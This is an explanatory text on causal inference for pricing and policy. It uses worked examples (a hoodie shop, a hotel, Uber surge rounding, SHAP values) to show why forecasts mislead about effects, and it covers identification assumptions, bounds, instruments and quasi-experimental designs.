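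In the worked example, suppose the records include the wholesale cost, which contributes an amount z to the log price. The variance of z is 0.0075, out of the 0.01 in Var(ν). Among weeks with the same cost, the variance of the log price is only 0.02 − 0.0075 = 0.0125, but price moves with demand as much as before. The slope becomes −2 − 0.02 / 0.0125 = −3.6, and the unexplained variance falls from 0.02 to 0.008. The extra error arises because adding the cost removes price changes that had nothing to do with demand, which were the useful ones for estimating the effect.

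Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, shows that including an instrument among the inputs of a linear model multiplies the confounding bias by 1/(1 − c²), where c² is the share of the variance in the decision that the instrument explains. Here c² is 0.0075 / 0.02 = 0.375, so the bias grows from −1 to −1.6. Pearl was criticizing a common recommendation to adjust for anything that predicts who receives a treatment. Exceptions exist in nonlinear models, but Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017), in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, found the same amplification in a wide class of models.

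With the residual r = log p − z, the best forecast can take either of two forms:

log q ≈ −3.6 log p + 1.6z

log q ≈ −2 log p − 1.6r

The two forms are the same equation, so they give the same forecast for every recorded week. Their forecasts differ when the analyst changes the price and holds the other input fixed. Holding r fixed is correct, because r stands in for unrecorded demand, which a new price doesn't change. Holding z fixed changes r, so the forecast is for a week with different unrecorded demand. Ebbes and colleagues prove in an appendix that the two forms always forecast equally well in large samples from a linear model, so no test of forecast accuracy can show which one to use.

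Even when every confounder is measured, the models that forecast best may not give the most accurate estimate of an effect. Double machine learning uses one model to predict the decision and another to predict the outcome, and analysts often choose both by their forecast error. Cao (2026), in *When Prediction Error Is Not Enough*, simulated data with a true effect of 1. Generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each characteristic, had the lowest prediction error for both decision and outcome, but their average estimate was 0.058 too high and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 55% of the time. Boosted trees, fitted to one part of the data and applied to another, predicted less well, but their average estimate was only 0.006 too low and their intervals contained the true effect 93% of the time. The additive models could not represent a combination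 of two characteristics that influenced both decision and outcome, so they made related errors in both predictions.

### One forecast that fits opposite effects

Many forecasting models used in hospitals and courts leave the decision out of their inputs altogether. Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, show that even a perfect model of this kind is compatible with opposite effects. In their example, a patient's outcome Y (higher is better) depends on a characteristic X, the treatment A and chance:

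Y = X + (effect × A) + chance

The treatment A can be read as a dose relative to some standard, so that A = −1 is one unit below it. Suppose that doctors in the past gave one unit more than the standard on average, and that each unit improves the outcome by 1. Patients with X = x then had an average outcome of x + 1. The average and spread of outcomes would be the same if doctors had instead given one unit less than the standard on average and each unit worsened the outcome by 1.

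The best forecast in both cases is f(x) = x + 1. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that among patients with the same forecast, the average outcome equals that forecast. No amount of data on X and Y could distinguish the two cases. The example doesn't even have a confounder, because the doses are unrelated to X.

Suppose a patient has X = 1 and a forecast of 2, and the treatment in fact helps. A doctor who wrongly believes that past doses were below the standard would conclude from the forecast that the treatment is harmful, and would give the standard dose. The expected outcome would be 1, but a dose one unit higher would have raised it to 2. The doctor would choose correctly if the model's documentation gave the average past dose.

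Accurate forecasts can also hide an effect in a randomised experiment if researchers use them in place of measured outcomes. They sometimes do this to save money, for example by predicting people's consumption from mobile phone records when they study cash transfers. Reich (2026), in *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis*, points out that a model could predict consumption well by learning who lives in a wealthy area. A cash transfer doesn't change where people live, so the estimated effect would be zero whatever the true effect was.

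In Reich's simulations, the true effect is 200, and the standard deviation is 1,400 for lasting differences between people and 600 for fluctuations over time. A model that captured the lasting differences perfectly and nothing else would explain 1,400² / (1,400² + 600²), or 84%, of the variance among untreated people, yet would estimate the effect as zero. Reich suggests checking whether the forecasts track changes in the same person's outcome between two periods. This would expose such a model, but it is only a conjecture that a model that tracks ordinary fluctuations will also capture the effect of a treatment.

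### Why feature importances do not show what to change

Many analysts use SHAP values to find out which inputs matter most to a model. These values divide the difference between one forecast and the average forecast among the model's inputs. In the worked example, price is the only input and the fitted slope is −3, so price has a SHAP value of −0.3 in a week when the log price is 0.1 above average. That value correctly describes the forecast, but the true effect of the higher price is −0.2.

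*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the calculation. The conditional version shows how the expected forecast changes when the analyst learns an input's value, and the interventional version shows how the forecast changes when the analyst sets the input to a baseline value. They agree only when the inputs are independent. The word "interventional" is easy to misread because the analyst changes a number in the model, not a price or a customer.

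In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Microsoft researchers Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. They trained a model on eight inputs and compared its SHAP values with the true effects, which they knew because they had written the simulation. The model relied most on discounts, advertising and reported bugs, and its SHAP values were misleading about the effects of all three.

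| Input | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewals | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discounts, fewer renewals | Small increase | Salespeople offer more to customers they expect to lose |
| Advertising spending | More spending, more renewals | None | The company advertises more to heavy users and after upgrades |
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None from reporting a bug, negative from encountering one | People who need the product use it more and report more bugs |
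| Sales calls | More calls, more renewals, but too weakly | Increase | The model attributes much of the effect to a separate count of interactions, which includes the calls |
| Regional economy | Better economy, more renewals | Increase of about the same size | None |

Someone would probably catch the error about bugs, since adding bugs is clearly not a way to win renewals. The error about advertising is more dangerous because it is plausible. The company could have raised its advertising budget and discovered the mistake only when renewals failed to improve. In this case, its records do include the confounders, usage and the time since the last upgrade. But forecasting did not require the model to separate them from advertising, because a single input that summarizes several causes is useful for a forecast.

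Dillon and colleagues explain that the SHAP values for the regional economy could safely be read as its effect because the economy was unrelated to the other recorded inputs and to anything unrecorded that affects renewals. An analyst can check only the first of these conditions from the data. The discount was also fairly independent of the other recorded inputs, but its SHAP values still had the wrong sign because salespeople were responding to how much each customer needed the product, which was not recorded. Finding that out requires knowing how the company sets discounts. Inputs that meet both conditions are rare unless the company has set them at random, as in an experiment.

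## Stating the effect and the assumptions that identify it

Before estimating the effect of discounts on sales, a company has to specify the type of discount, the alternative to it, the stores involved and the number of weeks over which it counts sales, because changing any of these can change the answer. An analyst then has to state the assumptions under which past records determine the effect. The effect is identified if the data and these assumptions together leave only one possible value for it.

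### Writing down the effect

| | Pricing | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 10% off the shelf price for one week, with a sign | A place on a 12-week training course |
| Compared with | The regular price and no sign | The usual help from the job centre |
| For whom | All of the chain's stores | People who enrolled last year |
| Over what period | That week and the eight weeks after it | The second year after the course |

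In potential outcomes notation, the average effect of the discount is E[Y(discount) − Y(regular price)], where Y is a store's sales over the nine weeks and the average is over all the stores.

When an action helps some people more than others, its average effect depends on which people are included. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the average effect on everyone from the average effect on the treated, those who received the action. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unemployed people enrol on a course that raises their yearly earnings by €3,000, and that it would raise the earnings of the other 900 by only €500. The effect on the treated is €3,000 and the average effect on everyone is €750. A government considering closing the course needs the €3,000 figure, while one considering making it compulsory needs the €500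 effect on those who did not enrol.

The period over which sales are measured matters because customers stock up. In *Decomposing the sales promotion bump with store data*, van Heerde, Leeflang and Wittink split the jump in sales during a promotion into sales taken from other brands, sales taken from other weeks and real growth in the category. Each part contributed about a third. If a discount sells 300 extra packs in its week, roughly 100 come at the expense of other weeks, so the manufacturer gains about 200. The shop also loses about 100 sales of other brands, so it gains only about 100. Marketing researchers had once attributed far more of the jump to other brands, hence the title of van Heerde, Gupta and Wittink (2003), *Is 3/4 of the Sales Promotion Bump Due to Brand Switching?*, which put the share at one third.

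### Consistency and interference

Consistency is the assumption that a case's recorded outcome is its potential outcome under the decision it received:

Y = Y(Z).

The consistency assumption fails when one label in the records covers several actions with different effects. Suppose a store sells 100 packs a week at the regular price, 140 when a shelf sign announces 10% off, and 110 when customers have to bring a coupon for the same 10%. If half of the past discounts were signs and half were coupons, the records show an average of 125 packs under "10% discount". That is a fair estimate of sales if the store repeats the same mixture, but a store that switches entirely to coupons will sell 110. The analyst can treat signs and coupons as two actions, or can state that the estimate applies only to the old mixture.

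Training programmes have the same problem on a larger scale, since "training" can mean a one-week workshop on writing a CV or a year of learning to weld. Consistency can hold even if courses differ, as long as the differences do not affect the outcome.

The assumption of no interference says that a case's outcome does not depend on the decisions made about other cases. Without it, Y(z) is not well defined, because a product's sales at a given price would also depend on its rivals' prices. Suppose two brands of coffee each sell 100 packs a week, and a discount on brand A raises its sales to 130 and lowers brand B's to 90. An analyst who uses B as the comparison would conclude that the discount sells 40 extra packs, when it added 30 to A's sales and 20 to the shop's total. If the shop discounted both brands, each might sell 115, only 15 more than before.

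Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured this error on Airbnb. They grouped listings that guests tended to view in the same search, then randomly assigned each group to one of two designs. In a quarter of the groups, they randomised each listing individually to a higher or lower guest fee. In the rest, all the listings in a group received the same fee. Using the individually randomised listings, they estimated that the higher fee reduced bookings by 0.207 per listing (in units that the company rescaled to hide the true figures). They attributed 32.60% of this estimate to interference. When a guest leaves a more expensive listing for a cheaper one nearby, one listing loses a booking and the other gains it, so the comparison overstates the fee's effect. The 32.60% is a lower bound, since guests can also move between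 groups. A second experiment, on the prices that Airbnb suggests to hosts, was too small to show a significant difference between the two designs.

The usual remedy is to make the case larger, so that most of the substitution happens inside it. For coffee, the case could be a store's whole coffee shelf in a given week, though this still misses effects on other categories. Leeflang, Parreño Selva and colleagues, in *Decomposing the sales promotion bump accounting for cross-category effects*, found that a promotion also raises sales of complementary products in other categories, by 20% of its own effect on average, and lowers sales of substitutes there by 11%. In the policy case, trained people may fill vacancies that untrained people would otherwise have filled. A pilot with 100 places in a large city will hardly change anyone else's chances, but a national programme might, so its effect could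 be smaller than the one measured in the pilot.

### Unconfoundedness and overlap

Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, for every decision z being considered,

Y(z) is independent of Z, given X.

The assumption is that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics X, the decision a case received carries no information about what its outcome would have been under any particular decision. It concerns potential outcomes, so recorded sales can still depend on price through the effect being estimated.

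Bertsimas and Kallus defend the assumption for an online car lender, where the interest rate is the price and the outcome is whether the customer accepts the loan. The lender set its rates using "credit information and other criteria". Earlier researchers had compared applicants within broad bands of credit score, but applicants within a band still differ in ways that probably influenced both the rate and their willingness to accept it. Bertsimas and Kallus argue that the assumption holds once X includes the exact score, the length and size of the loan, whether the car is new, used or refinanced, competitors' rates, the prime rate and who referred the applicant. Their argument depends on how the lender chose its rates, and would fail if staff had also used information missing from the data to cut the rate for applicants who seemed likely to go elsewhere.

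In evaluations of job training, earlier earnings are often the most important characteristic, because people tend to enrol when their earnings are low. Okubo (2026) reanalysed one such study in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, controlling for many combinations of recorded characteristics. The estimated effect on earnings ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of about $1,700. The swings between gains and losses came from combinations that left out earlier earnings. When Okubo treated earlier earnings as a confounder, the regressions gave gains of around $1,000, and estimates for participants were around $1,200 to $1,400. These results were compatible with those of a randomised experiment.

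Overlap is the requirement that every kind of case had some chance of each decision being compared:

P(Z = z | X = x) > 0 for every x among the cases of interest.

A shop that discounts on every match day has no record of match-day sales at the full price. An employment office that sends everyone to a course after a year without work has no untrained long-term unemployed people to compare with those it trained. The analyst can find such gaps by counting cases, then limit the conclusion to the kinds of case that received both decisions. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that estimating the effect on the treated requires less. The records must include comparable people who did not enrol for each kind of person who did, but they can also include kinds of people who never enrol.

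Adding characteristics to X can make unconfoundedness more plausible but overlap worse. If software sets each price by a fixed formula and X includes every input to it, unconfoundedness holds because nothing else influenced the price. But each combination of inputs then has only one price, so overlap fails and the analyst can't compare outcomes at different prices for the same inputs.

### Two demand models that fit the same sales

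Bertsimas and Kallus use their campus hoodie shop to show what happens without these assumptions. Two imaginary consultants, Alice and Bob, have to choose a single price of $20 or $28 for a hoodie that costs the shop $19. They have so many records that chance is no longer a concern. In every 90 days, the shop charged $20 on 45 days, selling one hoodie on 40 of them and two on the other five. It charged $28 on the other 45 days, selling none on 40 and one on five. (The preprint gives probabilities instead of days, and misprints the share of days with a price of $28 and no sales as 8/28. It should be 8/18, which is 40 days in 90.)

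Average sales were therefore 50/45 = 10/9 a day at $20 and 5/45 = 1/9 a day at $28. Alice assumes that each average would hold if that price were charged every day. Bob's model has the same recorded sales but different figures for what would have sold each day at the price not charged.

| | Days priced at $20 | Days priced at $28 | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: average sales at $20 | 10/9 (recorded) | 10/9 | 10/9 |
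| Alice: average sales at $28 | 1/9 | 1/9 (recorded) | 1/9 |
| Bob: average sales at $20 | 10/9 (recorded) | 46/45 | 16/15 |
| Bob: average sales at $28 | 19/99 | 1/9 (recorded) | 5/33 |

The shop earns $1 on a hoodie sold at $20 and $9 on one sold at $28. In Alice's model, the daily profit is 10/9, or $1.11, at $20 and exactly $1 at $28, so she recommends $20. In Bob's model, it is 16/15, or $1.07, at $20 and 9 × 5/33 = 15/11, or $1.36, at $28, so he recommends $28.

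Both models reproduce the records perfectly, and would still do so however many more sales we recorded. A different curve would not help, because both models agree with the same straight line, sales = 65/18 − price/8, whose errors are independent of price and equally spread at both prices, as regression textbooks require. The best price is not identified. A quantity is identified if any two models that imply the same distribution of recorded data also give the same value for it.

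Now suppose the shop also recorded whether there was a home game. There are six game days in every 90.

| | Days at $20 | Sold per day at $20 | Days at $28 | Sold per day at $28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home game | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No game | 40 | 1 | 44 | 1/11 |

The shop charged $20 on five of the six game days but on fewer than half of the others, and demand was higher on game days at either price. If prices were unconfounded given whether there was a game, sales would average (6 × 2 + 84 × 1)/90 = 16/15 at $20 and (6 × 1 + 84 × 1/11)/90 = 5/33 at $28. These averages match Bob's model, the only one consistent with both the records and the assumption, and $28 would be the better price. If the shop had instead set its prices at random, Alice's model would be the only consistent one and $20 would be better. The consultants' initial sales and price data are the same in both cases.

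The second table also shows that the shop had been discounting on the wrong days. On a game day it earns $9 at a price of $28 and $2 at $20, while on other days it earns about $0.82 at $28 and $1 at $20. If these were real records, a manager should worry that the game-day figure at $28 comes from one day in 90.

### Deriving the adjustment formula

The calculation for game days applies the adjustment formula, which expresses the average outcome of a decision using only recorded quantities. Its derivation starts from E[Y(z)], the average outcome if every case received decision z. The notation Y(z) assumes no interference, meaning that each case's outcome depends only on its own decision.

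| Step | What justifies it |
|---|---|
| E[Y(z)] = E[ E[Y(z) \| X] ] | Arithmetic: average within each kind of case, then over the kinds |
| = E[ E[Y(z) \| Z = z, X] ] | Unconfoundedness, with overlap so that each kind has cases at z |
| = E[ E[Y \| Z = z, X] ] | Consistency |

In the first line, average sales at $28 equal 84/90 of the no-game average plus 6/90 of the game-day average. Under unconfoundedness, the analyst can work out each of those averages from the days in that group that were priced at $28, even though most game days had a different price. Under consistency, what the shop sold on those days is what it would have sold if someone had set the price to $28.

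The inner average, E[Y | Z = z, X], is an ordinary forecast of the outcome from the decision and the recorded characteristics, and a predictive model can estimate it. The outer average has to cover all cases, in the proportions in which they occur. A forecast from price alone goes wrong because it averages over only the days with that price. Among days priced at $20, one in nine was a game day, compared with one in 15 among all days. Averaging over only the $20 days gives 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 2 = 10/9, the forecast that misled Alice. For the effect on the treated, the outer average covers only the treated cases.

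### Which variables belong in X

Deciding what to include in X requires a view of what causes what. A causal graph shows that view, with each variable as a point and each possible direct effect as an arrow. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) use three graph patterns to explain which variables to adjust for.

A confounder is a common cause of the decision and the outcome, like the home game in price ← game → sales, and it belongs in X. Brand is a confounder for the toy cars on Amazon that Chernozhukov and colleagues study, because a well-known brand can both charge more and sell more. Across 9,212 toy cars, they found almost no relation between price and a measure of sales based on Amazon's sales rank, with a 95% confidence interval for the slope from −0.008 to 0.050. After they adjusted for brand, type of toy and size, the interval ran from −0.10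 to −0.029, so higher prices went with lower sales.

A mediator is a variable through which the decision affects the outcome. On an online marketplace, a lower price can move a product up the search results, which brings in more buyers. Suppose a 10% price cut sells 20 more packs a week, 12 because shoppers like the price and 8 because more of them see the product. An analyst who compares weeks with the same search position will find an effect of 12. The seller gets all 20 from cutting the price, so X should not include search position. The 12 would be the right number if the position were going to stay fixed, for example because the seller pays for it.

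A common effect has arrows coming in from both sides. Customer ratings are often a common effect of quality and price, because customers rate good products higher and expensive ones lower. Suppose a shop sets prices at random on four equally common kinds of product.

| Price | Quality | Rating | Sold per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Poor | 4 stars | 70 |
| High | Poor | 3 stars | 50 |
| Low | Good | 5 stars | 120 |
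| High | Good | 4 stars | 100 |

The high price reduces sales by 20 whatever the quality, and a plain comparison of average sales, 75 at the high price and 95 at the low price, gives the correct effect. Among products with four stars, however, the expensive ones sell 100 and the cheap ones 70, so the high price seems to add 30 sales. This happens because the expensive four-star products are all good and the cheap ones are all poor. Adjusting for the rating therefore creates an association between price and quality that did not exist before.

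An analyst can make this mistake without putting anything in X, by choosing which records to use. A study of only the products with at least four stars would find average sales of 100 at the high price and 95 at the low one. Chernozhukov and colleagues give a policy example in which the effect of education on wages is estimated only from people who have jobs, although education also affects who has a job.

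Restricting X to variables fixed before the decision prevents most of these errors, but not all. Adding an instrument to X, for example, increases any confounding bias that remains. Cinelli and colleagues give another example, from studies of whether one person's civic engagement spreads to friends. The friendship may come first, but it depends on both people's personalities, and each person's personality also affects their engagement. Looking only at pairs of friends can therefore suggest an influence where there is none.

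Pearl's back-door criterion is a general test of whether adjusting for a set of variables is enough. A set passes if the decision affects none of its variables and it blocks every path between decision and outcome that begins with an arrow into the decision. The set blocks a path if it includes a common cause or mediator on that path, or if it leaves out a common effect on that path and everything the common effect influences. If the graph is correct, unconfoundedness holds given any set that passes. When an analyst is unsure of the full graph but believes that adjustment can work, Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest adjusting for variables that precede the decision and cause the decision, the outcome or both, except those known to affect the outcome only through the decision.

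Researchers can still disagree about which pattern a variable belongs to. Okubo's example is the extra pay that comes with joining a trade union. Occupation is a common cause if people in some occupations are more likely to join, but it is a mediator if joining helps people move to better-paid occupations. When the premium was estimated by adjusting for every combination of recorded characteristics, one estimate in five was negative, so the result looked fragile by the usual standards. Okubo then drew seven graphs for the rival views. Six allowed the effect to be estimated by adjustment, and all six gave a positive and statistically significant premium. In the seventh, occupation influences joining and then changes because of it, and no choice of recorded variables identifies the effect. A shop's special displays are similarly ambiguous, because a manager may put a product on display and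 then choose its price, or may display it because it is cheap.

### Bounds when unconfoundedness is doubtful

No analysis of the same records can show that unconfoundedness holds, because the assumption is about outcomes the records don't contain. Alice and Bob disagreed only about sales at prices the shop did not charge. Recording home games settled their dispute only by assuming that unconfoundedness then held, and two other consultants could have the same dispute about the days without a game. Placebo tests can cast doubt on the assumption, and sensitivity analysis can show how badly it would have to fail to change a decision. The case for it has to come from knowing how people made the decisions. Bertsimas and Kallus call the assumptions needed for identification "dubious" in most transaction data.

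An analyst who doubts the assumption can report a range. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which needs consistency and no interference but neither unconfoundedness nor overlap. Suppose that a share p of cases received decision z, that their average outcome was m, and that no outcome can be below a or above b. The other cases would have averaged somewhere between a and b under z, so

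p × m + (1 − p) × a ≤ E[Y(z)] ≤ p × m + (1 − p) × b.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a is 0 and b is 1, as in *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026). Suppose 30% of unemployed people took a course. Of those, 60% found work, compared with 50% of the rest. If everyone took the course, between 18% and 88% would find work. If no one did, between 35% and 65% would. The effect is therefore between −47 and +53 percentage points.

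This range is 100 points wide, as it always is for a yes-or-no outcome. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that the width is always b − a, half of what it would be without any data. The range also always includes zero, because the records cannot rule out that each case would have had the same outcome under either decision. Narrowing the range requires further assumptions, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each one contributes. The table does this for the hoodie. Each row adds one assumption, except the last, which replaces the others with unconfoundedness.

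| Assumption | Effect of $28 on daily sales | Daily profit at $20 | Daily profit at $28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop never sells more than two a day | −1.5 to +0.5 | $0.56 to $1.56 | $0.50 to $9.50 |
| And no day would sell more at $28 than at $20 | −1.5 to 0 | $0.61 to $1.56 | $0.50 to $5.50 |
| And average demand at either price was no weaker on the days priced at $20 | −1 to 0 | $0.61 to $1.11 | $1.00 to $5.50 |
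| Unconfoundedness given home games | −0.92 | $1.07 | $1.36 |

The assumption that sales do not rise with price comes from Manski, and few managers would dispute it for a hoodie. The assumption about demand on the cheaper days suits a shop that tends to discount when the campus is busy, but it would be false for the hotel, which charged more on busy nights. The two assumptions together still do not identify the better price, because the two ranges of profit overlap, but they do limit what the shop can lose. Choosing $28 would cost it at most $0.11 a day compared with choosing $20, while choosing $20 could cost it as much as $4.89 a day compared with choosing $28.

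## Finding variation that demand did not cause

An analyst who suspects an unrecorded confounder can sometimes still get a single estimate of the effect of price, rather than a range, by using price changes that had nothing to do with demand. Such changes might come from a new tax, a rounding rule or a manager's day off. There are four common ways to find or create them.

| Design | Where the price change comes from | What the analyst assumes | How it usually fails |
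|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | A random number | One case's price does not affect another's sales | Customers switch between the groups, or the test is too small |
| Instrument | Something that shifts the price, such as a fee | It is unrelated to demand and affects sales only through the price | It affects sales directly, or barely moves the price |
| Threshold | A rule that changes the price at a cutoff | Nothing else changes at the cutoff | Another rule uses the same cutoff, or people choose their side of it |
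| Before-and-after comparison with an unaffected group | A change that reaches only one group | Both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend | Someone made the change because they saw demand shifting |

### Randomised experiments

If a hotel picks each night's price at random, the price is unrelated to everything else about the night, recorded or not. Suppose the hypothetical hotel with quiet and busy nights tosses a coin each night for 200 nights to choose between €100 and €150. At either price, a busy night sells 25 rooms more than average and a quiet night 25 fewer. With about 100 nights at each price, the standard error of the difference in sales is 25 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 3.5 rooms. The estimate will therefore usually be within 7 rooms of the true effect of −30, whereas the hotel's old records, which also covered 200 nights, gave +10.

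The test is expensive because the coin toss sets prices without using what the manager knows about each night. The hotel would take in an average of €7,125 a night, compared with €7,625 under the manager's old practice, so 200 nights would cost it €100,000. A smaller price difference would cost less, but halving the difference also halves the effect, and the hotel would need four times as many nights to measure it with the same relative precision. A cheaper design lets the manager keep setting the price and adds random variation to it.

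### An instrument worked by hand

Suppose the hotel charges a booking fee on randomly chosen dates. The manager still considers demand when setting the room rate, and sometimes lowers the rate to offset the fee, so the total price rises by only €10 on average.

| | Dates without the fee | Dates with the fee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price, including any fee | €125 | €135 | +€10 |
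| Average rooms sold | 60 | 54 | −6 |

The effect of price is −6/10 = −0.6 rooms per euro. To see why, write a date's sales as a + βP + U, where P is the price, β is its effect and U is unrecorded demand. The difference in average sales between the two groups of dates is then

−6 = β × 10 + (difference in average U).

The hotel chose the fee dates at random, so the last term is zero apart from chance, and the analyst can estimate β without knowing which nights were busy. The estimate is −0.6 rooms per euro, which matches the true loss of 30 rooms for a €50 increase. The forecast implied a gain of 0.2 rooms per euro.

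The estimate is still subject to chance. With 200 dates in each group, the standard error of the difference in average demand is 2.5 rooms. Dividing by the €10 price difference gives a standard error of 0.25 rooms per euro for the effect, and a 95% confidence interval from about −1.1 to −0.1.

The calculation also relies on the exclusion assumption, that the fee affects sales only by changing the price. Some guests may dislike fees enough to leave the website even when the total price is competitive. If irritation alone reduces sales by one room a night, the total drop is 7 rooms and the estimate becomes −0.7. The hotel cannot detect this error from its records, which would look the same if guests were simply more sensitive to price. It could check by charging the fee on another random set of dates and cutting the room rate by the same amount. If sales fall on those dates, the fee has an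 effect of its own.

An instrument is weak if it hardly changes the decision, as when the manager offsets nearly all of the fee and the price rises by only €1.

| | Fee raises the price by €10 | Fee raises the price by €1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms lost because of the price | 6 | 0.6 |
| Estimated effect if the fee has no other influence | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Estimated effect if irritation costs one more room | −0.7 | −1.6 |
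| Price increase divided by its standard error of €2.50 | 4 | 0.4 |

With the weak instrument, a small breach of the exclusion assumption causes a large error, and confounding returns. When the fee adds only €1, most of the price difference between the two groups comes from chance, and the group that happens to contain more busy nights will have both higher prices and higher sales. The estimate therefore tends towards the misleading slope in the original records. A common rule of thumb is that the square of the value in the last row should be at least 10. It is 16 for the strong fee and 0.16 for the weak one.

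Even a strong instrument measures the effect only where it changes the price. If the manager cancelled the fee on every quiet night, the estimate of −0.6 would apply only to busy nights. An instrument also has to be used as a source of price changes, since adding it to a forecasting model as another input made the estimated effects worse.

### Jumps at a threshold

Uber raises its fares when too few drivers are available, so high fares and many ride requests tend to occur together, as on a rainy evening. In 2015 its software calculated an exact fare multiplier, but the app rounded it to one decimal place. A rider whose exact multiplier was 1.249 saw 1.2, and one at 1.251 saw 1.3. The two riders faced practically identical conditions, but the second rider's fare was about 8% higher.

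Suppose 60% of riders just below the cutoff request a car, and 57.6% of those just above it. The change in log requests is −0.041 and the change in log price is 0.080, so the elasticity is about −0.5. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, made this kind of comparison at many cutoffs, with almost 50 million observations from four US cities, and found elasticities mostly between −0.4 and −0.6. They also estimated that riders in those cities valued UberX in 2015 at $2.9 billion more than they paid for it.

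The design would fail if something else changed at the cutoff, for example if Uber also sent drivers a bonus whenever the multiplier was rounded up. Riders could hardly choose their side of the cutoff, because they saw only the rounded multiplier. The elasticities measure how riders responded to a fare when they saw it in the app. They may not predict the response to a permanent increase, which would give riders time to buy a bicycle or switch to a rival. The estimate also needs many cases, because only those close to a cutoff are comparable.

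### Hotel managers who update prices late

Suppose a hotel raises its price from €100 to €110 on 1 March and its average sales go from 70 rooms a night to 72. A similar hotel in the same town keeps its price the same and goes from 60 to 68. The town was evidently getting busier, and the first hotel sold 6 fewer rooms a night than if its sales had also risen by 8. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. Here it gives an effect of −0.6 rooms a night per euro, but this estimate is valid only if the first hotel did not raise its price because it expected its demand in March to change differently from its neighbour's.

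*Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, solves this problem by using managers' delays in changing prices. The nine hotels in the study paid a company whose software recommended a price for each room and date, based on bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices. Most were family businesses with about 50 rooms, and the managers had other work to do. At the median hotel, they had to change 300 prices by hand to cover the next two months. One manager rarely changed prices on Thursdays or Sundays.

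Suppose the software raises its recommendation from €120 to €140 on Monday because a conference has been announced, but the manager does not log in to change the price until Wednesday. Guests who book on Tuesday pay €120 and those who book on Thursday pay €140. Demand has already risen by both days, so the difference in bookings is due to the price. Garcia and colleagues compared cases with similar recommendations and different prices, and let an algorithm choose which of several hundred seasonal and other controls to include. For the median hotel, a €3 increase reduced bookings by about 1%. When they left out the recommendations and kept all the seasonal controls, many of the estimated effects were positive or close to zero.

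They also ran a difference-in-differences check on 819 occasions when a manager had copied the recommendations for a whole week of arrival dates. Bookings fell by about 1.2% per euro relative to similar rooms elsewhere, over three times the median hotel's figure. The standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.3% to 2%, so the two results are compatible, but the check supports the sign of the effect much better than its size. Even 819 occasions contain little information because few guests book a particular room on a particular day.

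The method assumes that the recommendation reflects everything the manager knows about demand. The company trained its clients to pass on local news, which makes the assumption more plausible. The assumption would be false for a loan officer who overrides a recommendation after talking to the applicant, because the override would reflect information about repayment. The managers' delays could also persist because they cost little. If all of an average hotel's 2,000 or so open prices were €7 off, it would lose only about €40 a day.

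The usual instruments did badly in the same data. Hotel costs rarely change from day to day, so they make poor instruments for daily prices. Economists often use prices in other markets instead, assuming those markets share the product's costs but not its local demand. With prices from hotels in other regions as instruments, most of the estimated effects of price on demand were positive, probably because the same weather and events move demand in several places at once.

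### Prices fixed before demand is known

A retailer with hundreds of shops usually has only a few prices per shop to learn from. In *Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning*, Gupta and Kamble show that such records need to satisfy a condition they call local exogeneity. Each shop must have had at least two different prices that were unrelated to chance ups and downs in its demand. The retailer can meet this condition by committing to prices before those ups and downs occur. It may still charge more in shops where it knows demand is strong.

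| | Lower price | Sold at the lower price | Higher price | Sold at the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop in a wealthy area | €10 | 100 | €12 | 90 |
| Shop in a poorer area | €6 | 70 | €8 | 60 |

Within each shop, sales fall by 5 for every extra euro. A single line through all four points has a slope of +5, because the wealthy area has both higher prices and higher sales. Comparing prices within a shop avoids this problem, but with only two prices per shop and ordinary week-to-week noise, each shop's estimated slope is very imprecise. Gupta and Kamble therefore combine information across shops but still compare prices only within each shop.

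The condition fails if a shop cuts its price halfway through the season because sales are disappointing. It also fails if the retailer commits to a price early but can already foresee the change in demand, as when it decides in September to discount in the week before Christmas. A final pair of test prices meets the condition, even if the shop has long adjusted its prices to demand, provided that it chooses both before it sees the sales at either.

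### Limits on testing prices on customers

Online sellers can randomise prices more easily than hotels, but customers may consider it unfair. Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, showed shoppers different prices for the same item from the same store in tests. An investigation by Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, found that some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did. Instacart ended its item-price tests in December 2025.

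The laws that followed in 2026 are mostly about surveillance pricing, the use of a customer's personal data to set the price that customer sees. New Jersey's governor signed a ban in July. MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) reports that the ban covers data collected online and by cameras, sensors and biometric monitoring in stores. PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that the state also stopped shops from introducing new electronic shelf labels for a year. Electronic labels make prices easier to change, so the freeze makes in-store tests more laborious.

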